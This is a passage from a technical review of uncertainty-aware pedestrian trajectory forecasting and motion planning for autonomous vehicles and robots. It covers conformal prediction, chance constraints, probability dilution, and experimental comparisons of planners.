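2. Forecast each of the k examples and measure the distance between the forecast and actual positions.
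3. Sort these k errors from smallest to largest.
4. For a permitted failure rate δ, calculate p = (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up to a whole number.
5. Use the p-th smallest error as the radius of a circle around every new forecast position.

With 99 past errors and δ = 5%, p is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the radius is the 95th smallest error. If a new pedestrian is no different from the others, her error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when added to the list. It exceeds the 95th smallest past error only if it ranks 96th or higher, which has a probability of 5%. This argument depends only on ranks, so it holds for any forecaster and any distribution of errors.

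It also holds for point forecasts, so a developer can add a 95% region to a forecaster that outputs only one position, without retraining it. But every pedestrian then gets a circle of the same size. This is the fixed margin discussed earlier, except that data instead of judgement sets its width.

To vary the region's size, the method can divide each error by a predicted scale before sorting. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) does this with scales computed from the training data. For a Gaussian forecaster, the natural scaled error is the Mahalanobis distance d. If the 95th smallest of 99 past values of d is 3.1, the 95% ellipse must extend 3.1 standard deviations instead of the theoretical 2.45. The half-axes of the earlier ellipse grow from 1.96 m and 0.98 m to 2.48 m and 1.24 m. The probabilistic forecast determines how the regions differ between people, and the conformal step corrects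 their overall size.

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues object that conformal prediction needs enough data for separate training, calibration and test sets, and that it doesn't improve the forecaster itself. Both points are fair, but their loss function comes with no guarantee about new pedestrians. The two methods can be combined.

The conformal guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023) explain in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* that the coverage from a particular set varies around the target, and varies less for larger sets. With a 95% target, the standard deviation of the coverage is about 2.2 percentage points for 99 examples and 0.7 for 999. A developer has only one calibration set, and its coverage may be below the target.

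*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested conformal prediction on vehicle forecasts, with 1,000 calibration examples and 1,000 random splits of the data. Split conformal prediction met its 90% coverage target on average, but it failed a stricter requirement that at least 90% of calibration sets each give 90% coverage. Variants designed for that requirement met it.

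### Covering a whole path

If each of 12 forecast steps has its own 95% region, the whole path may stay inside the regions less than 95% of the time, because the pedestrian has 12 chances to be outside. To keep the failure rate for the whole path to at most 5%, Lindemann and colleagues divide it by the number of steps, so each region may miss the pedestrian at most 5% / 12 ≈ 0.42% of the time. The probability of at least one miss can't exceed the sum of the individual probabilities, which is at most 5%.

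This division requires more data. The p-th smallest error exists only if p is no larger than k, which here means (k + 1) × 0.05 / 12 must be at least 1, so the method needs at least 239 examples, compared with 19 for a single step. With exactly 239, the radius at each step is the largest error in the calibration set, so one unusual person can determine it.

The regions also tend to be larger than necessary. A pedestrian who is outside the region at one step is often outside it at the next, so adding the probabilities counts the same person repeatedly. In a simulation with three pedestrians, 20 steps and 2,000 calibration examples, Lindemann and colleagues aimed for 95% and covered 498 of 500 test cases, or 99.6%.

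Cleaveland and colleagues avoid the division by giving each recorded path a single score, its largest weighted error:

R = max(α₁R₁, α₂R₂, …, α_T R_T),

where R_t is the error at step t and α_t is a weight. The conformal method finds one limit C for this score, and the radius at step t is C/α_t. If R is below C, the person is inside the region at every step, so there is nothing to add up, and 19 examples are again enough to give a finite radius.

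The weights matter because errors grow with time. The last step usually has the largest error, so with equal weights its radius applies to every step. Suppose typical errors are 0.1 m at the first step and 1.2 m at the last. If the weights are the inverses of these errors and C is 2.2, the radii are 0.22 m and 2.64 m. With equal weights, both would be around 2.6 m, and the car would have to avoid a large circle around a person whose next position is almost certain. Cleaveland and colleagues choose the weights by optimisation on one part of the calibration data and find C on the other, because using the same examples for both would invalidate the guarantee.

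### When new pedestrians differ from the recorded ones

The ranking argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new errors is equally probable. This holds when the errors are drawn independently from the same population. Successive errors along one person's path aren't exchangeable because each depends on the one before, so researchers treat each whole path as a single example.

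Liang, Luo and colleagues (2025) write in *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* that exchangeability rarely holds in real deployments. For example, a developer may calibrate on office workers at midday, and the car may then drive past a school. The vehicle can also change how people walk, although Lindemann and colleagues assume it does not. They suggest enlarging the regions to cover every distribution within a chosen distance of the recorded one, but the developer then has to guess how much pedestrian motion on the street will differ from the recordings.

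Online methods adjust the regions during operation instead. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, replace the fixed failure rate δ with a working value δₜ that changes after each observation:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ).

The term eₜ is 1 if the person was outside the region and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast the working value adjusts. With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.02, a miss lowers the working value by 0.019, which enlarges the next region, and a hit raises the value by 0.001. One miss therefore balances 19 hits, which gives the intended miss rate of 1 in 20, or 5%.

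This rule does not require exchangeability, but its guarantee is weaker. It applies only to the average over a long run, and Dixit and colleagues proved it only for forecasts one step ahead. The software must also wait 4.8 seconds to score a forecast for 4.8 seconds ahead, and by then it has issued many more with the same fault. A series of misses can push δₜ below zero, which makes the region infinite. In the example above, three misses in a row are enough.

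In simulations by Guo, Ni and colleagues (*CoCoNav*, 2026), the older rule repeatedly produced infinite regions when the pattern of errors changed. CoCoNav, their navigation system for robots in crowds, adjusts the radius directly and keeps a separate one for each forecast step. Part of the adjustment responds to the latest hit or miss, and part to the accumulated excess of misses over the target. Because a forecast's error is known only later, the software compares it with the radius it stored when it issued that forecast.

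In a simulated crowd of eight people, the robot reached its goal in time in all runs with the new rule, compared with 20% of runs with the older one. With the new rule, it also took about half as long. However, its collision rate was 20% with the new rule and 10% with the older one, so this small test provides no evidence that the new rule made the robot safer.

Guo and colleagues also proved that the long-run share of one-step misses approaches a value no higher than the target. The convergence may be slow, because the permitted excess over the target shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/ln T, where T is the number of steps. Going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. They also combine the errors of all visible pedestrians into one number, the square root of the sum of their squares. If nine people are each 0.3 m from their forecast positions, the combined error is 0.9 m, and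 a radius that covers it keeps the robot 0.9 m further from each of them.

Online methods enlarge the radius only after a pedestrian has been outside it. This limitation matters more for cars than for small robots. If the first miss is a child who runs in front of the car, the correction comes too late to protect her.

### People the average leaves out

Even a valid 95% guarantee may not protect the people most at risk. Suppose 90% of pedestrians walk straight and 10% step into the road. If the regions contain the straight walkers 99% of the time, this group contributes 0.90 × 99% = 89.1 percentage points to the overall coverage. The people who step out need to contribute only 5.9 points to reach 95%, which means covering 5.9/10 = 59% of them. The regions would miss the other 41%, more than eight times the stated 5% miss rate, and checks of overall calibration would not reveal this because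 total coverage would still be 95%.

*Predictive Semantic Safety* states that its guarantee is an average over recorded and new cases and does not apply to a particular scene. The usual remedy, Mondrian conformal prediction, divides the calibration examples into groups and finds a separate radius for each. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025) uses this method for medical forecasts so that the stated coverage holds within each group of patients.

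Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, did something similar for vehicles in nuPlan, a large collection of recorded drives. They calibrated separately for four kinds of driving scene, using 8-second forecasts. They counted a vehicle as covered if the regions around any one of several predicted paths contained it throughout. They also used a risk score based on the size of each forecast's regions to estimate how long the forecast stayed usable. The last column of the table gives this time for the 80% target.

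| Scene | Coverage and mean area, 80% target | Coverage and mean area, 95% target | Usable forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 91.1%, 29 m² | 99.0%, 529 m² | 3.9 s |
| Pick-up and drop-off areas (labelled "roundabout") | 84.8%, 41 m² | 96.5%, 390 m² | 2.5 s |
| Lane change | 82.7%, 69 m² | 93.7%, 657 m² | 0.8 s |
| Intersection | 83.0%, 303 m² | 95.8%, 1,312 m² | 1.1 s |

Coverage was near or above the target in every kind of scene, which a single radius for all of them would be unlikely to achieve. But the large regions at intersections show that the forecasts there were imprecise. A region of 1,312 m² is as large as a square with 36 m sides, and a car could hardly plan a path around it. Separate calibration reveals this imprecision, but only a better forecaster can make the regions smaller at the same coverage.

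Grouping by scene works because the software can recognise an intersection when it makes the forecast, but it can't tell in advance who will step off the kerb. *Particle-Based Conformal Prediction for Contact-Aware Uncertainty Calibration in Stratified Configuration Spaces* (2026), which concerns robots that handle objects, describes a method that groups the calibration examples partly by what happened afterwards, using a rule fixed independently of those examples. Applied to pedestrians, the method would find one radius from people who waited and another from people who crossed, then draw both regions around every new person at a kerb. Whether she waits or crosses, the region for that action contains her with the stated probability.

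The calibration set must then include enough people who stepped out. Covering 12 forecast steps by dividing the failure rate among them requires 239 such examples. If one recorded pedestrian in 100 steps out, that means recording about 24,000 pedestrians. The second region also extends into the road for everyone standing at a kerb, whether their chance of crossing is 20% or 0.1%. A car that had to avoid both regions would slow or stop for everyone at a kerb, so its planner also needs a calibrated probability that each person will cross.

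## How a planner avoids the regions where a pedestrian may be

A planner can use a probabilistic forecast to keep the car out of the pedestrian's confidence region, limit the probability of hitting her, penalize that probability when scoring plans, or prepare separate plans for the different things she might do. The choice matters even if the forecast is well calibrated, because growing uncertainty makes the car more careful under some of these methods and less careful under others.

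### Calculating the probability of a collision

The probability of a collision at a given moment is the forecast density integrated over the positions where the pedestrian's body would overlap the car.

To simplify this calculation, many planners replace the car's rectangular outline with circles. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning*, cover a vehicle of length l and width w with N circles of radius √((l/2N)² + (w/2)²). For a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, a single circle needs a radius of 2.4 m and extends 1.5 m beyond each side. Three circles need a radius of only 1.17 m and extend 27 cm beyond each side. The circles always contain the whole car, so the calculated probability is never too low for the given forecast. The team designed the method for two vehicles, where the other vehicle's heading is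 also uncertain, but heading doesn't matter for a pedestrian modeled as a circle.

The usual alternative is Monte Carlo sampling, in which the software draws many positions from the forecast and calculates the share that overlap with the car. Tolksdorf and colleagues object that this takes many samples and that the estimate varies between calculations, like the sampled forecasts described earlier. If the true probability is 1%, an estimate from 1,000 samples has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. A plan at a 1% limit could therefore pass in one calculation and fail in the next, which can stop an optimiser from settling on a path.

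Trevisan and colleagues made sampling fast enough for a robot in a crowd. Their planner compares 400 candidate paths of 20 steps each, so it must estimate 8,000 collision probabilities in every planning cycle. For each future step, it samples one set of pedestrian positions and reuses that set for all 400 paths. When checked against an analytical solution, its estimates wrongly put the collision probability below the limit less than 2% of the time.

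### Keeping out of the confidence region

*RALTPER* (Chi, 2024) describes a planner that keeps the car entirely outside each pedestrian's confidence ellipse. A Kalman filter supplies a Gaussian forecast of the pedestrian's position. The planner sizes the ellipse with the formula given earlier, so that the pedestrian's chance of being outside it equals the accepted probability of collision. It then keeps the car's outline at least a minimum distance from the ellipse. It represents the car as a rectangle instead of a set of circles, which leaves more usable room in a narrow lane. The ellipse covers only the position of the pedestrian's centre, so the minimum distance has to allow for the pedestrian's body.

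If an ellipse contains the pedestrian 95% of the time, a car that stays outside it can hit her at most 5% of the time. The actual probability is usually much lower, because the remaining 5% is spread around all sides of the ellipse and the car occupies only a small part of that space.

A planner can also avoid a set of whole paths. Chen, Rosolia and colleagues (2020), in *Reactive motion planning with probabilistic safety guarantees*, reduced more than 140,000 three-second recordings of highway cars to 17 typical paths. They trained a network to mark which of these were possible in a given scene, then lowered its thresholds until it missed none of the paths that cars took in a separate set of 63,786 recordings. This gave them 99% confidence that the network would miss fewer than 0.039% of new cases. The measured rate was 0.016%. They considered this too high for real driving, although a missed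 manoeuvre does not always cause a crash.

For a person at a kerb, this method would leave the space between the "waits" and "crosses" paths free, whereas a single ellipse would cover it. But pedestrians move less predictably than highway traffic, so 17 paths would probably not be enough.

### Limiting the probability directly

A chance constraint requires the computed probability of collision to stay at or below a chosen limit δ. For a Gaussian forecast, a planner can convert this limit into a minimum distance. Let D be the distance from the centre of the car to the pedestrian's forecast position, R the distance at which their bodies touch, and σ the standard deviation of the forecast along the line between them. The planner draws a straight line across the near edge of the overlap circle and treats every position beyond it as a collision. She crosses the line if her error toward the car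 exceeds D − R, which has a probability of Φ(−(D − R)/σ). Keeping this probability at or below δ requires

D ≥ R + zσ,

where z is the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian error exceeds with probability δ. For a limit of 1%, z is 2.33.

If R is 1.2 m (half the width of a 1.8 m car plus 0.3 m for the pedestrian's body), the required distance is 2.36 m when σ is 0.5 m and 3.53 m when σ is 1.0 m. The rule is somewhat cautious because it counts every position beyond the straight line, including many where the pedestrian would not touch the car. At these distances, the probability that the pedestrian is inside the overlap circle is about 0.7% and 0.5%, respectively.

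The rule also takes little computation. Mohamed, Ali and Liu (2025), in *Chance-Constrained Sampling-Based MPC for Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments*, similarly convert the chance constraint into a condition with no random variables, so a robot can check many paths among pedestrians in real time.

If the forecast has several modes, the limit applies to the sum of the collision risks in each mode, weighted by that mode's probability. For a person with a 20% chance of crossing, a planner can meet a 1% limit by accepting a 5% risk of hitting her if she crosses, provided the risk is negligible if she waits. If her chance of crossing is only 0.9%, the car could drive through her forecast crossing position and still meet the limit. A limit of 1% is therefore too loose for an encounter that happens many times a day.

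### Dividing the risk between steps and people

A plan with 20 future steps and five pedestrians has 100 combinations of step and pedestrian, each with a chance of collision. If each chance is limited to 1%, the risk of the whole plan could be far above 1%. *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (De Groot, Ferranti and colleagues, 2023) explains that many planners limit the total risk with Boole's inequality, the rule that Lindemann and colleagues used to divide a failure rate among forecast steps. To keep the total at 1%, the planner limits each combination to 0.01%. This raises z to 3.72 and the required distance for σ = 0.5 m from 2.36 m to 3.06 m.

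| Rule | Distance for σ = 0.5 m | Distance for σ = 1.0 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1% limit for each step and pedestrian | 2.36 m | 3.53 m |
| Stay out of the 99% region at each step | 2.72 m | 4.23 m |
| 1% limit divided among 20 steps and 5 pedestrians | 3.06 m | 4.92 m |

As with the confidence regions, the division is cautious mainly because it counts the same person at several steps. Suppose the risk is 0.05% at each of 20 steps. If the steps were independent, the total risk would be just under 1%. If the same rare error caused the collision at every step, the total would be 0.05%, a twentieth of the sum. Splitting the same few seconds into shorter steps also increases the sum, even though the car and the pedestrian move exactly as before. Adding the risks from different people is more accurate if their movements are independent and the risks are small.

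Dividing the 1% allowance equally among the steps also wastes much of it on moments when the car is far from anyone. De Groot and colleagues describe planners that give more of the allowance to the dangerous steps and less to the others, which reduces the waste but not the repeated counting.

Directly limiting the risk of the whole plan avoids both problems, but it used to take too long to compute. De Groot and colleagues compare typical computing times, which vary with the hardware and the chosen limit.

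| How the planner treats the steps | Forecasts it can handle | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the risks | Gaussian, and others in newer versions | 10 ms |
| Multiplies the probabilities of safety | Gaussian | 100 ms |
| Adjusts each step for having avoided earlier collisions | Gaussian | 10 ms |
| Limits the risk of the whole plan, earlier methods | Any | 1,000 ms |
| Limits the risk of the whole plan, de Groot and colleagues | Any | 10 ms |

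The earlier whole-plan methods are about ten times too slow for a planner that has 100 ms for each plan, as in the benchmark described above.

### Requiring safety against sampled futures

De Groot and colleagues' method is fast because it avoids calculating the probability of a collision. Before the vehicle drives, they work out how many samples the chosen limit on that probability requires. In each planning cycle, the software draws that many possible futures from the forecast, each containing every pedestrian's path over the whole planning horizon. It then looks for an efficient plan that avoids a collision in all of them. A person who walks faster than expected in one sample does so throughout it, so the planner doesn't count the risk from her again at every step.

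The number of samples required depends on the collision-probability limit. If a plan's true collision probability were 1%, the chance that it would be safe in all of 299 independent samples would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%. This calculation assumes the plan was chosen independently of the samples, but the planner fits its plan to them, so it requires more. Usually only a few samples restrict the plan, and removing any of the others would leave it unchanged. In a simpler, convex version of the problem where at most five samples can restrict the plan, the standard bound requires about 900 samples for the same 1% limit and 5% chance of error.

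Gaussian forecasts give a small probability to positions very far from the mean, so one extreme sample can put a pedestrian in the only gap and block the road. De Groot and colleagues therefore draw extra samples and remove some of the most restrictive ones before planning, and their bound accounts for the removals. They also state that the guarantee applies to the forecast distribution, not to real pedestrians, so drawing more samples can't make up for a badly calibrated forecast.

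### Treating risk as a cost

A chance constraint does not distinguish between a risk of 0.01% and one of 0.9% if both are below its limit, so the planner will take the riskier path to save a fraction of a second. A planner that includes risk in its cost function weighs the added risk against the time saved, which favors the safer path when the saving is small. But the cost function alone sets no upper limit on risk, so a large enough saving in time could outweigh any risk.

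Trevisan and colleagues' planner penalizes each path in proportion to its collision probability and adds a much larger penalty if that probability exceeds a limit. If every path exceeds the limit, the planner can still choose the least dangerous one, whereas a strict constraint would leave it with no plan.

The planner that Trevisan and colleagues describe outputs a weighted average of the candidate paths, so it can steer toward the middle when good candidates pass on both sides of a pedestrian, like the network trained on drivers who passed on both sides. They acknowledge that the final plan may therefore exceed the limit. The robot carries out only the first action before planning again, and they expect the planner to settle on one side eventually. They also always include standing still among the candidates, which helps the planner find a braking manoeuvre if the others fail.

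A planner can minimize conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over a chosen worst share of cases, such as the worst 5%. Suppose one plan has a 1% chance of hitting a pedestrian at 30 km/h and another has a 1% chance of hitting her at 10 km/h. Both meet a 1% chance constraint. In the worst 5% of cases, the average impact speed is (1% × 30 + 4% × 0) / 5% = 6 km/h for the first plan and 2 km/h for the second, so the planner chooses the second. Mohamed and colleagues cite a planner that uses this measure to rely less on the assumption of Gaussian errors. But an estimate from 100 samples would use only the five worst, so it could change a lot between planning cycles.

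### One first move, two later plans

All these rules look for a single plan that is acceptable whatever the pedestrian does. This is often more cautious than necessary, because the car will soon see whether she waits or crosses. Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2024), in *RACP*, describe a contingency planner, which prepares a separate plan for each possibility but requires all of them to begin in the same way. It minimises

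cost of the shared part + Σ P(intention) × cost of the later plan for that intention.

The plans separate at a moment called the branching time. According to *Motion Planning under Uncertainty* (2024), the central rule of such planners is that the controls must be identical in every branch until then. This is necessary because the car can't yet know which branch it will need.

Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h is 40 m from the point where a person at the kerb may cross. A single plan that is safe whether or not she crosses has to stop the car before that point, by braking steadily at about 2.7 m/s² after a 0.3-second delay. A branching plan could instead slow the car at 2 m/s² for one second, to 43 km/h. If she starts to cross at that moment, the car can still stop in time by braking at 3.0 m/s² after the same delay. If she stays on the pavement, the car drives on, having lost little time.

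The shared part of the two plans must leave the car able to stop. If the car held 50 km/h for two seconds before the plans separated, stopping would require braking at 12 m/s², far more than the 7 m/s² of a hard stop.

Contingency planning therefore depends on identifying the pedestrian's intention by the branching time. Mustafa and colleagues warn that if the other person's intention is still unclear then, the car may follow the wrong branch and cause a collision. A later branching time reduces this risk but makes the plan more like a single cautious one. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) describes a planner that adjusts how long it waits before choosing a branch.

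Mustafa and colleagues also note that forecasters usually estimate the probabilities of different intentions poorly. Their planner corrects these probabilities with Bayes' rule as it observes the other road user. If a person has a 20% chance of crossing and then makes a movement that is four times as common among people who cross as among people who don't, the chance rises to 0.2 × 4 / (0.2 × 4 + 0.8) = 50%. Errors in these probabilities matter less if every branch must remain safe, because they then change only the weight of each branch in the planner's objective function. They matter more if the planner saves time by dropping unlikely intentions, because no branch then covers those intentions.

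This is important because the number of branches grows quickly with the number of pedestrians. Five pedestrians who may each wait or cross produce 2⁵ = 32 combinations, each with its own branch. The examples in all three papers involve vehicles, and drivers in marked lanes may have fewer options than people on foot.

### How uncertainty can make a plan look safer

Suppose the forecast puts a pedestrian exactly where the car will be, and the two collide if their centres come within 1 m of each other. If the error in the forecast position follows a circular Gaussian with standard deviation σ metres, the collision probability is 1 − e^(−1/(2σ²)), which is 86% when σ is 0.5 m but only 2% when σ is 5 m. The probability falls because the pedestrian's position is less certain, even though the forecast position is the same. Engineers who calculate collision risks for satellites call this effect probability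 dilution.

The table also shows the probability if her forecast position is 3 m from the car, and how far the car must stay from that position to avoid her 95% region.

| σ | Collision probability, forecast in the car's path | Collision probability, forecast 3 m away | Distance needed to avoid the 95% region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 86% | 0.002% | 2.2 m |
| 1 m | 39% | 1.1% | 3.4 m |
| 2 m | 12% | 4.1% | 5.9 m |
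| 5 m | 2.0% | 1.7% | 13.2 m |

At 3 m, increasing the uncertainty σ first raises the collision probability, because the distribution spreads into the car's path, and then lowers it, because the distribution becomes so wide that little of it is in any one place. The region, however, always grows with σ. A planner that avoids regions will therefore keep further away from a person it can't locate well, while one that relies on the collision probability may drive closer.

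In *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) argue that dilution is a symptom of a general problem. If the standard deviation of the distance between two satellites is ten times their combined radius, an analyst will always calculate at least a 99.5% probability of a miss, even if the satellites are about to collide. A low alarm threshold helps less as the uncertainty grows. With the 0.044% threshold that a NASA team used for high-risk encounters, an analyst would detect 91% of head-on collisions when the standard deviation is ten times the combined radius, 65% when it is 20 times, and none when it is more than about 34 times.

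Balch and colleagues proved that if a method describes an unknown quantity with an ordinary probability density, there is some false statement to which it will almost always give a high probability. The proof uses a very small area around the true position. The distribution puts little probability there, so it gives a high probability to the false statement that the object is outside that area. Most such statements do not matter in practice, and the researchers accept that engineers have to check this case by case. But "the satellites will not collide" and "the pedestrian will not be in front of the car" both have this form.

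Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, confirmed the problem in a simpler model of two satellites that collide if they come within 2 units. With a measured distance of 5 units and a standard deviation of 2.5, the usual calculation gives a collision probability just under 5%. A method they designed to have the right error rate over repeated measurements gives 22% confidence in a collision. They argue that the fault comes from how the usual method converts uncertainty about position into uncertainty about distance, so a different calculation can remove it. Balch and colleagues instead recommend that operators move a satellite whenever the two confidence regions overlap, so that the collision rate can't exceed the rate at which the regions fail to contain the satellites' true positions.

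The argument applies only partly to pedestrians. A satellite's path is already fixed, and the uncertainty about it comes from poor measurements. Balch and colleagues accept that dilution makes sense if the movement itself is random. A person wandering around a square really is unlikely to be in any particular spot five seconds from now. If σ is 5 m and the forecasts are calibrated for pedestrians like this one, a computed risk of 2% means that about 2 in 100 such encounters would end in a collision.

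If σ is large because the sensors have barely seen the pedestrian, the same 2% may be a correct average, but it is an average over people who are in the car's path and people who aren't. Approaching slightly more slowly and taking a few more measurements would distinguish the two groups. In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events*, Hejduk, Snow and Newman compare this to knowing only that two cars are somewhere in a large car park. The cars are probably not side by side, but that doesn't show that anyone has found them to be far apart.

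Hejduk and colleagues nevertheless recommend using diluted probabilities like any others. In a test on about 11,000 recorded satellite encounters, avoiding regions required 6 to 10 times as many manoeuvres as applying the usual threshold. They also argue that operators should move a satellite only on clear evidence, partly because operators already accept the risk from debris too small to track, which accounts for about 95% of potential collisions. This reasoning is less persuasive for a car, because slowing down causes little disruption compared with moving a satellite, and most of the people a car could hit are visible to its sensors.

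They also tested a compromise that reduces σ step by step and uses the highest collision probability found as the risk. For the pedestrian forecast 3 m from the car with σ = 5 m, the risk would be 4.1% instead of 1.7%. In the satellite data, this rule roughly doubled the number of manoeuvres.

The straight-line chance constraint also avoids dilution. Balch and colleagues explain that dilution occurs because the set of colliding positions is bounded, so a wide enough distribution puts most of its probability outside that set. The area beyond a straight line is unbounded, so the required distance R + zσ keeps growing with σ.

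### A probability limit that stopped applying

Dilution is most dangerous when the permitted risk is high. With a 1% limit and an overlap radius of 1 m, a planner that uses the exact collision probability would drive straight at a forecast position only if σ exceeded 7 m, which is unusual for a pedestrian a few seconds ahead. With a 20% limit, it would do so at a σ of 1.5 m.

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues used a 20% limit in the robot experiment described earlier. Their planner approximates the collision probability by multiplying the forecast density at the robot's position by the area A in which the two bodies would overlap. To keep the result at or below the limit p, it requires

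d² ≥ −2 ln(√det(2πΣ) × p / A),

where d is the Mahalanobis distance from the robot to the forecast position. The robot and the pedestrian each have a radius of 0.2 m, so A is π × 0.4² ≈ 0.50 m². For a circular Gaussian, √det(2πΣ) is 2πσ², and the condition becomes

d² ≥ −2 ln(2.5σ²).

The right-hand side reaches zero when σ² = 0.4, or σ ≈ 0.63 m. Above that value it is negative, so every position satisfies the condition, including the pedestrian's forecast position. Only a second constraint then keeps the robot's centre away from the forecast position, by at least 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.8 m regardless of σ, which is the fixed margin of a planner that uses point forecasts.

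A calibrated circular forecast with a σ of 0.63 m has an average error of about 0.79 m. On UNIV, the networks' average errors at the last forecast step ranged from 1.15 m to 1.46 m, so calibrated forecasts would often exceed this σ at the later steps. Even at a smaller σ, the fixed distance is always stricter than the probability constraint for circular forecasts, because the constraint requires at most 0.54 m, which occurs at a σ of 0.38 m. The constraint can matter for elongated forecasts, since it requires 1.18 m along the walking direction if σ is 1.0 m in that direction and 0.2 m across it.

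The planner still responds to uncertainty through its cost function, which includes a penalty proportional to 1/d. At 2 m from the centre of a circular forecast, d falls from 4 to 2 when σ rises from 0.5 m to 1.0 m, so the penalty doubles. Better calibration could therefore have changed the robot's behaviour, but for roughly circular forecasts the experiment tested this penalty, not the 20% limit. With a 1% limit, the probability constraint would remain active up to a σ of about 2.8 m.

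## Collisions avoided, time lost and vehicles that stop moving

Few experiments have compared similar planners with and without information about forecast uncertainty, and most of those used small robots or simulation. In these tests, planners that use the information usually have fewer collisions and take slightly longer. Some also stop when they could have kept moving. Many tests leave out how people respond to the vehicle.

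### A small robot in a crowded corridor

Trevisan and colleagues made the clearest comparison. They simulated a small wheeled robot in a corridor 6 m wide while 4, 8 or 12 pedestrians walked from one side to the other, steering around each other and the robot. The team compared its planner with a version that used only the mean forecast. Both assumed that pedestrians would keep a constant velocity, so the main difference was whether the planner also accounted for possible errors in this assumption.

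The team also tested the sampling planner by de Groot and colleagues and a Frenét planner, which generates candidate paths relative to the line of the corridor and scores them partly by risk. The table shows the share of about 100 runs in which the robot reached the end without a collision, and the average time it took.

| Pedestrians | Mean forecast only | Trevisan and colleagues | De Groot and colleagues | Frenét planner |
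|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 86%, 18.8 s | 100%, 19.1 s | 99%, 19.6 s | 91%, 20.2 s |
| 8 | 61%, 18.8 s | 98%, 19.7 s | 96%, 20.3 s | 82%, 20.9 s |
| 12 | 43%, 19.0 s | 98%, 19.9 s | 96%, 21.3 s | 74%, 22.3 s |

With 12 pedestrians, the mean-only planner failed in 57% of runs, while Trevisan and colleagues' planner failed in 2%. The safer planner took 0.9 seconds longer per run, or about 1.6 seconds of extra driving for each failure it prevented.

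In another test, eight pedestrians could turn diagonally at random, and the forecast gave a probability for each possible turn. The mean-only planner succeeded in 78% of runs and the risk-aware planner in 99%, and both took the same time, 19.7 seconds.

The other two planners also used probabilities but were less successful. The Frenét planner chose the candidate with the lowest total cost, which could still carry a high risk in a dense crowd. De Groot and colleagues' planner braked whenever it found no acceptable plan, which made its times longer and much more variable.

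The size of the advantage may partly reflect a weak baseline. Trevisan and colleagues don't report testing the mean-only planner with a wider fixed margin, which might have prevented some of its collisions. They drove a real robot among five people for 65 seconds without a collision, but they didn't test any other planner with the robot.

### A vehicle among replayed pedestrians

In *Uncertainty-Aware DRL for Autonomous Vehicle Crowd Navigation in Shared Space*, Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2024) simulated a larger vehicle with a top speed of 15 km/h. They used recordings from a shared space in Hamburg, where cars and pedestrians mix without separate lanes. The simulated vehicle replaced one of the recorded cars, and the pedestrians repeated their recorded movements, so they could not step aside for it.

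The team trained its planners by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards and penalties over many simulated drives. It compared them with planners that optimise a path at each step. A drive ended in a timeout if the vehicle took at least 15 seconds longer than the human driver.

| Planner | Collisions | Timeouts | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no forecast | 7% | 9% | 13.4 s |
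| Learned, no forecast, extra penalty for speed near people | 2% | 9% | 15.2 s |
| Learned, forecast positions only | 5% | 5% | 14.5 s |
| Learned, forecast with uncertainty | 2% | 3% | 14.6 s |
| Learned, true future positions | 2% | 3% | 14.5 s |
| Optimising, fixed distance from forecast position | 7% | 9% | 15.3 s |
| Optimising, probability limit, overconfident forecast | 9% | 7% | 14.9 s |
| Optimising, probability limit, wider forecast | 5% | 7% | 15.5 s |

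Golchoubian and colleagues report that accounting for uncertainty reduced collisions by 40%, from 5% of drives to 3%. The test set had only about 60 drives, so this means two collisions instead of three. Their results also give the uncertainty-aware planner's collision and timeout rates as 2% and 3% in one place and 3% and 2% in another. Depending on which is correct, the two learned planners differ by one or two collisions, which could easily be chance.

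One planner without a forecast did about as well on collisions. Its training penalised driving fast close to people more heavily, and it learned to slow down near them. It had more timeouts than the planner with uncertainty and took 0.6 seconds longer on average. In this test, slowing down near people may have accounted for much of the safety, and the forecasts may mainly have saved time.

Among the optimising planners, the quality of the probabilities mattered more than whether a planner used them at all. The planner with the overconfident forecast had more collisions than the one that kept a fixed distance, while the planner with the wider forecast had fewer. These differences are also only one or two collisions, but their direction is what one would expect if a planner relies on forecast regions that are too small.

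Replayed pedestrians probably make collisions more common, as in the earlier robot experiment, but they can also make a test easier. They behave as they did around the original driver, who may have waved them across or stopped for them, so a vehicle that follows a similar path benefits from their reactions to that driver. The human drivers had no collisions in the replay and took 16.1 seconds, longer than any planner in the table.

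### A real car and a pedestrian dummy

The test closest to ordinary driving used a real car at 50 km/h. In *Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Automated Emergency Steering*, Tolksdorf, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues (2026) started from German accident data on 1,541 pedestrians who were killed or severely injured, 75% of them in four kinds of accident. The team built a car to handle these four kinds of accident by braking or by steering around the pedestrian within its lane.

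The car's software estimates the probability of a collision by sampling and multiplies it by a severity based on the kinetic energy of the car and the pedestrian. It then chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest total. The team compared this measure, only in simulation, with a deterministic one based on severity and distance. At each of 200 moments in a drive, both methods chose between driving on, braking and steering. The simulation recorded whether each choice was correct but did not carry it out.

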